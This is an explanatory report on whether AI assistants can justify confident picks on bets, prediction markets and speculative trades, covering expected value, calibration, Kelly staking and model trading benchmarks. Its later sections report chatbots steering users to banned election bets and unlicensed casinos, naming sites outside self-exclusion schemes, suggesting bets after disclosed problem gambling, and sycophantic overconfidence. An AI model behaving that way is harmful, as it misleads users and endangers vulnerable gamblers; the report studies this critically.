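# When an AI assistant should give confident recommendations on bets and speculative trades

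## What a bet, a speculative trade and an investment are, and what a recommendation claims

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which team to bet on, whether to buy a certain share or coin, and how much to stake. An assistant can name a pick outright, give odds and reasons but leave the choice to the user, hedge (add so many caveats that little of the answer is left), or decline. Any of these responses can leave the user worse off. For example, a confident pick may lose money, and a refusal may withhold a fact about fees that would have saved some.

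Whether a confident pick is justified depends on both how likely the outcome is and what price the user pays to bet on it, though people easily confuse the two.

### Odds, margins and expected value

A bet at American odds of -110 risks $110 to make a profit of $100. If it wins with probability *p*, the average result is 100*p* − 110(1 − *p*) dollars. Dividing that by the $110 stake gives the bet's expected value, which is the probability-weighted average gain or loss per unit staked. The expected value is zero when *p* is 110/210, or 52.4%. This is the break-even probability, and a bettor who wins less often than that at these odds loses money over time. For any odds, the break-even probability is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the profit. Odds of +150, where a $100 stake makes a profit of $150, break even at 100/250, or 40%.

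Bookmakers commonly offer -110 on both sides of a point spread, a handicap that makes the contest roughly even. If one person bets $110 on each side, the bookmaker takes in $220, pays the winner $210 and keeps $10, or 4.5% of stakes. A bettor who picks sides by tossing a coin loses the same percentage on average. A very good bettor who is right 55% of the time, about five more wins per hundred bets than the coin-tosser, is 2.6 percentage points above break-even and gains 5 cents per dollar staked.

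The same arithmetic applies to roulette, where skill makes no difference. An American wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black and 2 green. A dollar bet on red wins a dollar 18 times in 38 and loses a dollar the other 20, for an average loss of 2/38 of a dollar, or 5.3 cents. A dollar bet on a single number pays 35 to 1 and wins once in 38 spins, so it also loses 5.3 cents on average. In sport, nobody knows the true probability, so a bettor can have an edge or wrongly believe in one.

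Real sportsbooks keep more than 4.5% of stakes. In 2025, US sportsbooks kept roughly 10%. Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025* puts their revenue at $16.89 billion, and Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026) puts stakes at about $165 billion. The share varies with results. Figures in SoloAzar, a gambling trade publication, show that sportsbooks kept 8.1% of stakes in June 2026 and 12.5% a year earlier.

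Most of the gap comes from parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. The margin compounds with each added bet. A single even-chance bet at -110 returns about 95 cents per dollar on average, while a parlay of four such bets, if they are independent and their odds are multiplied together, returns about 83. In the few states that report parlays separately, they bring in 60–75% of revenue from 25–35% of the money staked, according to Stanford IFDM. At the midpoints of those ranges and an overall margin of 10%, parlays would cost bettors about 22 cents per dollar staked and all other bets under 5. An assistant can therefore partly answer "which bet should I place?" without any knowledge of sport, because single bets lose less on average than parlays.

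Bettors tend not to see this cost. In a study described in the Stanford brief, Brown, Grasley and Guido recruited 444 people who had bet at least $100 in the previous month and, with their consent, collected their betting accounts' transaction histories. The participants expected roughly to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Those who put a larger share of their money on parlays misjudged their results by more.

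Bank of America Institute's *Online betting platforms* (2026) found that the bank's customers get back less than 75 cents for each dollar they send to betting platforms. This shortfall is larger than the platforms' margin on each bet, because people stake the same deposit repeatedly and bank data don't include winnings still held in betting accounts. Someone who bets an entire balance six times in a row at -110, with no edge, has about 76% of it left on average.

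### Three kinds of risk

The public loses money on average when it bets against a margin, because the bookmaker's or casino's revenue is the money that bettors don't get back. One person can still come out ahead, through luck or a real edge. A bet with a negative expected value isn't necessarily foolish, either. In Siena Research Institute's *American Sports Fanship Survey* (2026), 92% of bettors gave fun and excitement as a reason for betting. A $10 bet that makes a match more exciting costs between 45 cents and a dollar on average, which is cheap entertainment. But 85% also said they bet because they thought they could make money, and a bet made for that purpose should be judged by whether its expected value is positive.

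Speculation is trading to profit from a price move, usually over a short time and often with concentrated or borrowed money. If someone buys a share on Monday and its price jumps on Tuesday, the buyer gains what the seller gave up. The market rises very little on average over days or weeks, so short-term trading is roughly zero-sum before costs and negative-sum once traders pay commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. The economist William Sharpe argued in 1991 that active traders as a group hold the market, so together they earn its return minus their costs.

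Diversified long-term investment has a positive expected return because companies earn profits, pay dividends and grow. Shareholders' gains don't have to come from other traders' losses, so they can all gain at once. Over the past century, shares in the large developed markets have returned an average of several per cent a year above inflation, though with some losing stretches of ten years or more. This record supports an assistant that recommends a cheap, broad fund to someone investing for thirty years, but not one that recommends a single share for a gain within days.

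The public does not always distinguish between these. In a Bank of America Institute survey of 2,351 people in March 2026, 20% regarded sports betting as a type of investment, and a larger share said the same of contracts on prediction markets. Prediction markets are exchanges, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract costs 55 cents and pays $1, the buyer breaks even when the event has a 55% chance of happening, or slightly more once the fee is included. These markets resemble short-term trading in that traders pay one another, which makes them zero-sum before fees, but 89% of Kalshi's fee revenue comes from sport. Bloomberg's *BofA Sees a $1.1 Trillion Market for Sports Event Betting in US* (2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts assume an average fee of about 1%. An amateur can lose more than that, because the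 person on the other side of the trade may know more.

Options give the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. They are also zero-sum between buyer and seller. A shareholder may sensibly buy one as insurance. A speculator who buys one needs the asset's price to move far enough in the right direction before that date, and can be right about the company and still lose everything paid for the option. Leveraged contracts let a trader hold a position many times larger than the deposit. At ten times leverage, a 10% fall wipes out the deposit, even if the price recovers the next morning. The trader also pays costs on the full position.

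Meme coins are crypto tokens that trade on popularity and have no earnings behind them, so buying one is close to a casino bet. Sellers can take out only what later buyers put in, minus fees and whatever the coin's creators make by selling their own coins.

Whether something is speculation or investment depends on how a person holds it as well as on the instrument. The same share is speculation for someone who buys it for a week with borrowed money and a small part of an investment for someone who owns it through a pension fund.

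### Four forms of answer

Suppose a user asks which side to take in tonight's basketball game. The home team is favoured by 4 points, and the bookmaker offers -110 on either side of that handicap. An assistant could answer in four ways.

| Form | Possible answer | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The home team is favoured by 4 points, at -110 either way, and will play without its usual point guard. | The facts are correct and current. |
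| Estimate | The home team has about a 51% chance of winning by more than 4. | Things the assistant calls 51% likely happen about 51% of the time. |
| Recommendation | Bet on the home team at -110. | The true chance is above 52.4%. |
| Instruction to stake an amount | Put $50 on the home team at -110. | The true chance is above 52.4%, and a $50 loss fits this user's means and purpose. |

The user can act on either the recommendation or the instruction immediately, but both contradict the estimate. At 51%, the home team is the more likely winner, but a bet at this price needs a 52.4% chance to break even, so it loses money on average. An assistant that goes from "more likely than not" to "bet on it" has ignored the price, and a fluent paragraph about injuries and recent form makes the omission easy to miss. If the away team's chance is 49%, the right advice on these numbers is to bet on neither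 side, which is also a recommendation and one the assistant can give with some confidence.

Recommending an amount adds a claim about the person receiving the advice. Even a bettor with an edge can stake too much. Someone who wins 55% of the time and bets everything on each game has a 91% chance of being broke within four bets. In financial law, much also depends on whether advice addresses a particular person's circumstances.

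Some recommendations need no forecast. In an experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Each fund takes a commission *β* from every purchase and a fraction *α* of the final sum, so an investor who pays in *x* each period ends up with (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) times a growth factor that is the same for both funds. The fund with the larger (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) therefore pays more whatever the market does. For example, if one fund charges $1 and 5% and the other charges $4 and 2%, an investor who pays in $50 each period compares $46.55 with $45.08 and should choose the first fund. At $200, the figures are $189.05 and $192.08, so the second fund is better. An assistant that knows the fees and the amount paid in can say flatly which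 fund is better, and uncertainty about the market is no reason to hedge.

An assistant might also go further than an instruction and place the order itself. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a scale of five human roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within agreed limits. An assistant that recommends falls in the middle, where the AI compares the options and the human decides. The user still has to place the bet, so the effect of a recommendation depends on what the user does with it.

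### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is how sure the assistant's wording or number sounds, such as "a lock", "probably" or "80%". Calibration is how closely such statements match what happens. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 60% of the things it calls 60% likely will occur. A single answer isn't enough to judge calibration, because even a well-calibrated assistant's 60% forecasts fail about 40% of the time.

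In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that works for any yes-or-no event. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose two assistants pick the same five teams to win, and four of them do. The assistant that gave each pick an 80% chance scores (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5, or 0.16. The other gave each pick 99% and scores 0.196, which is worse only because it overstated its confidence.

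A respectable Brier score is not enough to justify recommending bets. An assistant that gives every evenly handicapped game a 50% chance will be well calibrated but useless to a bettor. The score also barely changes with differences in probability that decide whether a bet makes money. If the true chance is 55%, an assistant that says 52% worsens its expected score by only 0.0009, the square of the three-point error. Yet at -110, a bet with a 52% chance loses money on average, while one with a 55% chance makes money. To justify a pick, an assistant has to be calibrated finely enough to tell those two chances apart, and to know whether the chance is above or below the break-even point set by the price.

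### How many people ask

Estimates of how many retail investors use AI vary widely, largely because some pollsters ask about information and others about decisions. Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey that included 836 UK retail investors, found that 54% had used AI for information related to investing, but only 11% had used it to generate ideas on what to invest in. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports that 23% of UK retail investors in a Fidelity International survey used AI to support investment decisions. Across 13 countries, eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) found that 19% of retail investors were using AI tools to pick or alter investments in August 2025, up from 13% a year earlier.

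American surveys also report smaller shares when they ask about making investments rather than seeking advice. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) describes a Gallup poll in which about 1 in 5 adults who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. Among all US adults, Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) found that 11% had used AI to research investment options and 5%, or more than ten million people, had made a specific investment based on its output.

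Young and inexperienced people ask AI for help with investing most often. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* covers 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or would consider buying them. Four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing, and 38% of the whole sample thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone.

The trade association of fantasy sports and gaming companies (FSGA, 2026) found that 25% of fantasy players and sports bettors use AI tools to inform their decisions. In Britain, YouGov found that 16% of bettors had done so in the past year, and 33% of those aged 18 to 34. YouGov's question covered choosing a bookmaker as well as choosing a team.

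All of these numbers depend on what people remember and admit. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) instead uses a sample of 1 million real conversations from March and April 2026. The study counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, not requests for facts or general opinions. About 6% of conversations qualified, and 11% of those concerned personal finance, or six or seven in every thousand conversations overall. That count includes questions about debts and household budgets as well as shares and coins, so requests for a speculative pick are rarer still.

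## Can an AI assistant know better than the market price?

An assistant that recommends a bet for profit is disagreeing with the people whose money set the price. It may be right, but only if it has information they lack or has analysed the same information better.

### What the price already contains

Suppose a basketball team's point guard hurts an ankle in the morning. The first bettors to find out bet against the team, and the bookmaker, whose staff follow the same news, changes the odds. People keep betting until the odds no longer look wrong to anyone with enough money to move them. By evening an assistant can find a dozen articles about the injury and describe it accurately, but it is no longer a reason to bet against the team.

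The economist Eugene Fama called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. No market is perfectly efficient. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to do so. Some profit has to remain for people who find facts early or analyse them well, and it tends to go to very few of them. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Avoid Prediction Markets* cites a Wall Street Journal study of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, in which fewer than 2,000 accounts made 67% of the profits.

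An assistant might beat the price by getting news first, but one that searches the web reads articles after publication, when automated traders have often already acted. It might instead beat the price with a better model. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gambler Bill Benter did this in Hong Kong horse racing. He built a statistical model of the races, then combined its probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. Even a successful professional treated the price as evidence and corrected it only where he had reason to.

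An assistant may also know better than the price in neglected markets. The price of a minor-league match or an obscure Polymarket question can stay wrong because professionals have too little to gain from correcting it. The user usually has little to gain either, because few people are willing to take the other side and the gap between buying and selling prices can be larger than the error.

### The closing price as a yardstick

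The closing price is the last one before an event starts. By then it reflects the line-ups, the weather and the bets of everyone who waited. Later prices tend to be better forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared two market prices for each of 3,175 questions and found a Brier score of 0.0767 for the later price and 0.0843 for the price ten days earlier (lower is better).

Serious bettors compare the price they got with the closing price. If someone buys a contract at 50 cents and it closes at 54, the purchase was probably good, whichever team wins. A bettor who keeps paying 50 cents for contracts that close at 47 probably has no edge, even during a winning streak. This comparison removes the luck of the result, so it can reveal skill much sooner than wins and losses do. It is less reliable in a small market, where the bettor's own order may have moved the price.

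### Forecasting against people and prices

In the newest test, *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) chose 150 questions that were open on Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026. Every two days, they saved what four web search services returned for each question. They later gave saved results to AI models, with the market price removed, and asked for probabilities. At the last forecast before each event, the market's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.176. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 0.217 and 0.220, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model that OpenAI released after the questions had settled, scored 0.208. Blending the models' forecasts with the market price gave worse results than using the price alone.

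Where the models trailed the market badly, missing information hurt their accuracy far more than misreading the information they had. For one album that sold 61,000 copies in its first week, the highest projection in the search results was 46,000, while traders gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000.

On ordinary sports bets, the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. But if the market's probabilities were exactly right, even that gap would mean the models' probabilities were typically off by about six percentage points, which is too much to justify a bet at -110.

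Tao and colleagues also simulated buying the side a model favoured whenever its probability differed from the price by more than five points. Selling at the next forecast, usually two days later, lost money for every model because prices tended to move away from the model's estimate. If later prices are more accurate, the models were mostly wrong when they disagreed with the market.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, tested assistants in the form that ordinary users get, with web search switched on. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss and could place a virtual bet of up to $100. None beat the market's Brier score, though the best came within 0.002. Their returns differed much more than their forecasts did:

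| Forecaster | Total staked | Return on stakes | Share of bets against the market favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% |

Favourites won slightly more often than their odds implied in this tournament, so someone who put $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%, without any analysis. The profits that three of the four assistants made are therefore weak evidence that they can pick winners. Claude cited the market in every forecast but bet against it more often than not, which explains most of its loss.

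In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's public contest, scores forecasts on economic data, conflicts, and questions from prediction markets. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with a multi-stage search for evidence. The human scores date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with new systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison for this reason, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has a financial interest in the result.

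Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a more direct contest from January to April 2026, in which people and AI systems answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. That gap means the bots gave roughly 1% less probability to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or about 18% less probability.

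Matching excellent forecasters is still easier than beating a market price, because the price combines the views of many people, including excellent forecasters who use AI tools. When Dominus reanalysed ForecastBench's market questions, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did clearly better after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price, and its own baseline models would have scored higher if they had repeated that price instead of adjusting it.

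### Models with money to stake

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall could still profit by betting only where the market is wrong. Grady and colleagues tested this by having models bet on a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model received decades of match data, could write its own prediction software, and had to bet at least a penny per matchday at the closing odds. They ran five models five times each, and every model lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 8%, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11% and Kimi K2.5 lost 90%. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything.

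Closing odds with a margin of about 5% are a hard test, and newer models have replaced all five. The results are still informative, because the models lost mainly by estimating probabilities less accurately than the market on the bets they chose. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season, which was about the best decision it could have made.

AI models have also done poorly in live markets. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31%. The same models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter time and could search the whole exchange for opportunities.

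In an earlier contest called Alpha Arena, six models traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks, also with $10,000 each. Qwen3 Max finished in November 2025 with $12,231 and GPT-5 with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. *LiveOption* (2026) tested AI agents on three tasks: trading options that expired the same day, using options to bet on companies' earnings announcements, and using options alongside a portfolio of shares. Typical returns were negative in all three.

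A trader can profit from shares without skill, because most shares rise when the market does. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested agents in simulated US stock trading through a rally, a bear market and a crash. Beta is the return that comes from moving with the market, and alpha is the remaining return, which might reflect skill. The agents bought the shares with the most positive news, but they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines.

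The best evidence that AI can beat a market comes from specialised trading systems. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of one AI forecasting company reports turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another founder reports beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to tell anyone. The accounts are still plausible, since somebody wins the money that most traders lose, and software can check hundreds of small markets for pricing mistakes every week.

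A trading system chooses which markets to enter, but a chatbot gets whatever question the user asks, usually about a popular game or a famous coin, where the price is hardest to beat. A single forecast from one of the specialised systems also took five minutes and cost $8, so someone using it for a $10 bet with an expected gain of 5% would pay $8 to make an expected 50 cents.

### Remembered answers and lucky runs

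Researchers often test forecasters on past events because the results are already known, but a model may have seen those results in training. During the Premier League simulation in *KellyBench*, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley. It still followed its statistical model, but another system could bet on the result it remembered and give a different reason. This leakage makes models look better than they are, so the losses in *KellyBench* are more convincing than a profit would have been.

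Web search can leak results as well. A preview of a match may keep its original date after an editor turns it into a report of the result. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after 60 of their questions had settled, telling the search services to return only pages from before the forecast. For 92% of the questions, the pages from one service, Exa, all but stated the outcome. Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 with those pages and 0.224 with pages saved at the time of the forecast. A tester who relied on the date filter would have concluded that Gemini was far better than the market.

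Tests on future events avoid leakage but are still vulnerable to luck. A person who picks sides by tossing a coin has a 41% chance of being ahead after 20 bets at -110, and a 31% chance after 100. Luck also affects models' results. In *KellyBench*, GPT-5.4 gained 34% in its best run and lost 33% in its worst, with the same matches and odds. Wang found that two runs of the same model, differing only in random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

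### How overconfidence affects the stake

When an assistant also recommends an amount, an error in its probability does more damage. The standard formula for the stake comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. If *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the net win per unit staked, the fraction of the bankroll to stake is

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + *bf*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Kelly's fraction maximises the average logarithm of these multipliers, *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*), and therefore the long-run growth rate. If the formula gives an *f* of zero or less, not betting maximises growth.

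At -110, *b* is 100/110, or 0.909. Suppose an assistant believes that its picks have a 58% chance of winning. The formula gives 0.58 − 0.42/0.909, so the user stakes 11.8% of the bankroll each time. If the true chance is 52%, the right stake is zero. A typical run of 100 bets has 52 wins, each of which multiplies the bankroll by 1.107, and 48 losses, each of which multiplies it by 0.882. After those bets, the user has 48% of the starting bankroll.

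The size of the stake causes most of this damage. A bet with a 52% chance of winning at -110 loses only 0.7 cents per dollar on average, so someone who stakes 1% of the original bankroll on each of the 100 bets expects to lose less than 1% of that bankroll in total. Many professionals guard against errors in their estimates by staking only part of the formula's stake. The table gives the median change in the bankroll after 100 bets at -110 when the assistant estimates a 58% chance of winning.

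| True chance of winning | Full Kelly stake (11.8%) | Quarter of the Kelly stake (2.95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | −52% | −6% |
| 55% | −4% | +11% |
| 58% | +89% | +32% |

In the middle row, at 55%, the user has a real edge, better than most professionals can sustain, but still typically loses money at the full stake because the assistant overstated that edge by three points.

Models can recite this theory without applying it. Nearly every model in *KellyBench* discussed Kelly's formula, but in 7 of the 25 runs the model wrote code for it and never used the code when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version that staked a quarter of the formula's amount, then accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on one match between Burnley and Luton. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) recommends handing trades to a separate system that enforces risk limits outside the model's prompt. Those limits would stop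 a bet like Kimi K2.5's.

### When everyone gets the same pick

Suppose an assistant does find an edge, such as a contract that costs 50 cents but has a 55% chance of paying $1. The first user to buy it expects to gain 5 cents before fees. But each purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the price rises. Once it reaches 55 cents, the next user who gets the same confident answer no longer has an edge.

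In many prediction markets this happens quickly. Astral Codex Ten describes human traders who can bet only a few thousand dollars before a mistake in the price disappears, so a few hundred people betting $10 each would be enough to remove it. When asked whether the $2 million could grow at the same rate again, the founder said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Sportsbooks can change the odds on a popular pick and limit the stakes of customers who keep winning.

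A wrong pick does more harm when many users follow it, because their buying raises the price. They might push a contract with a 50% chance of paying $1 up to 60 cents, and whoever sells to them at that price gains 10 cents on average. A trader could also ask the assistant in advance which meme coin it recommends, buy that coin, and sell it to the users who follow the recommendation.

Using several assistants doesn't help much. In the World Cup test, four products from four companies picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and about a third of those unanimous picks were wrong. Someone who checks ChatGPT's pick with Gemini and Grok will usually get the same pick, but the three answers aren't independent evidence for it. AI agents may soon trade on such picks without any human step. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026)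 reports that customers of the investing app Public can now have AI agents trade real-world events directly.

Better models won't necessarily help an assistant beat the market price. Professional traders can consult the same models before the assistant's user does, so prices will come to include much of what the models can work out.

### Services that sell AI picks

*Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes two AI betting services. Monster.bet is a chatbot that predicts winners for $77 a month, and Rithmm lets customers build prediction models for $30 a month or more. The article cites no audited record of profits for either. Monster.bet keeps a history of each customer's own bets, but that doesn't show a newcomer how all of its picks performed.

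A checkable record would list every pick, published before the event, with the price available at that moment and the closing price. Without the complete list, a service can advertise only its winners. The picks also have to earn back the fee, and even a customer who wins 55% of bets at -110 has to stake $1,540 a month to cover the fee for Monster.bet.

Some AI forecasting companies enter their systems in public tournaments, where anyone can check the results. Preseen, the company behind the reported $2 million on Kalshi, came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two human entrants. Its entry was 40th partway through the summer contest.

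## What assistants say when asked for a bet or a stock, and why

An assistant can rarely beat the market price, so it has good reason to discourage most people who hope to profit from a bet. But when researchers and journalists have posed as bettors, popular assistants have usually helped them find somewhere to bet, even where a state bans the bet or a regulator has blacklisted the site.

### Where to bet

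The best-documented test concerns the 2026 US Senate race in Texas, where betting on elections is a crime. For *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Princeton researchers Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) told five chatbots that they lived in Austin and wanted to put $100 on the race. They asked for the current odds and a place to bet, without naming a platform, and then asked whether any restrictions applied. They ran this conversation ten times on each of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Perplexity's free model, using free accounts with memory switched off.

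In 48 of the 50 runs, the first answer directed the user to a prediction market, usually Kalshi or Polymarket. In 37, it presented the market as a lawful place to bet, sometimes adding that the law is unsettled. Before each run, the researchers had asked the same chatbot in a separate conversation whether betting on elections is legal in Texas, and every answer mentioned the state's ban. Fewer than half of the answers to the would-be bettor mentioned it, most of them as a caveat. When the user asked about restrictions, the chatbots generally still endorsed the markets they had suggested.

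Courts disagree about whether federal law overrides state bans like this one, so an answer that calls the bet lawful isn't plainly false. But it presents a contested position as settled to someone who could face a criminal charge if it is wrong. The chatbots could state the ban when asked about it, but often didn't mention it when asked about odds and venues.

The test has no comparison runs in which the user lives in a state that allows election betting, so it can't show whether mentioning Austin changed the answers. The user had also already decided to bet, so the results are little evidence of whether chatbots encourage people who are undecided.

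Chatbots have also recommended casinos that have no licence to operate where the user lives. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a two-week test by Investigate Europe, a group of journalists. Reporters questioned seven chatbots in the national languages of ten European countries. Some prompts asked for the casinos with the biggest bonuses, and others for casinos that skip identity checks. Three quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed sites. According to counts for individual chatbots on AlienWP, a technology website, Meta AI recommended an unlicensed casino in response to 27 of 30 prompts, Gemini to 26 and ChatGPT to 22.

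The most worrying answers concerned self-exclusion schemes, which let people bar themselves from every licensed gambling site in a country. Many people who join one are trying to stop gambling. When reporters asked for casinos that Britain's scheme doesn't cover, all seven chatbots named some. Grok presented these casinos' lighter rules as an advantage, calling the experience "more flexible and potentially more rewarding". Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos, while ChatGPT and Copilot sometimes named them and added warnings.

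OpenAI told the reporters that ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and offered facts and lawful alternatives. That doesn't fit the result in Greece, where a request for good bonuses and fast payouts returned ten casinos, all on the regulator's blacklist.

A Dutch test reached similar results with simpler questions. *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* (Evans, 2026) reports that the consultancy XY Legal Solutions ran the test in August and September 2026. The KSA is the Dutch gambling regulator. *Onderzoek KVA* (Noeken, 2026) lists ten tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and three series of three questions. In the neutral series, the testers asked for the best online casinos in the Netherlands and then for a top 50.

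*Ai‑aanbieders verspreiden valse informatie over illegale goksites* (van der Beek, 2026) reports that all ten tools named unlicensed gambling sites at some point, and that eight did so after neutral or mildly leading questions. Gemini, Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat also presented unlicensed casinos as legal or as holders of a Dutch licence. The request for a top 50 partly explains why the tools named unlicensed sites, because the Netherlands licenses only a few dozen operators and a list that long is likely to include others. It doesn't excuse calling those sites licensed, since a chatbot could check the regulator's public register.

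The KVA, which commissioned the test, awards a quality label to websites that advertise online gambling. Those websites earn commission when they send players to casinos, so chatbots that answer the same questions compete with them. The KVA therefore has a motive to criticise chatbots, but its main claim is easy to check against the register.

### Which side to back

Tests that ask for picks are smaller and less systematic. *Human vs ChatGPT in NFL Week 1 betting picks* (Zaksheske, 2026) compared a columnist's picks with ChatGPT's for the opening week of the American football season. It covered ten picks in total, too few to show skill on either side. Someone tossing a coin would get at least seven of ten right 17% of the time.

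In September 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini suggested a bet on a college football game to Jon Reed, a journalist at CNET, even though he had just asked them for help with problem gambling. When he began a new conversation by mentioning the gambling problem, he got a refusal instead. One reporter's chats can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the order of a user's messages can determine whether an assistant suggests a bet.

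The World Cup test by Ding and colleagues offers better evidence on how assistants turn an estimate into a bet. The four products' forecasts were similarly accurate, but Gemini staked almost six times as much as ChatGPT, so something other than accuracy determined how much each one bet.

### Training that rewards confident and agreeable answers

Assistants answer this way partly because of how companies train them. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

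This method is poorly suited to forecasts. Someone who rates an answer to "who will win tonight?" in the afternoon can't know whether it is right. Even after the game, one result is almost no evidence of whether 60% was a better estimate than 80%. The rater can judge whether the answer reads well, and a clear pick with three reasons may read better than an admission that the price is probably fair.

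In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that the reward models they tested tended to give higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a related effect. Before reinforcement learning from human feedback, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to answers on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often those answers were right, but afterwards they matched less closely. GPT-4 is an old model, and exam questions differ from sports bets, but the report shows that a model can lose calibration after it has learned the relevant facts.

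Raters also like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which of two answers people preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Someone who asks "Is this coin about to take off?" has often half decided to buy it, so an assistant that tends to agree with users will lean towards yes.

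Tests of factual knowledge can encourage guessing too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If developers choose between models by such scores, they will favour the ones that guess.

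Taking points away for wrong answers removes this incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1.1 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 52.4% sure. That is also the break-even probability for a bet at -110, where a loss costs 1.1 times what a win gains. Models trained on ordinary tests don't face the penalty that a bettor faces on every pick.

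Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess, so a strong model doesn't have to guess often. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In November 2026, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

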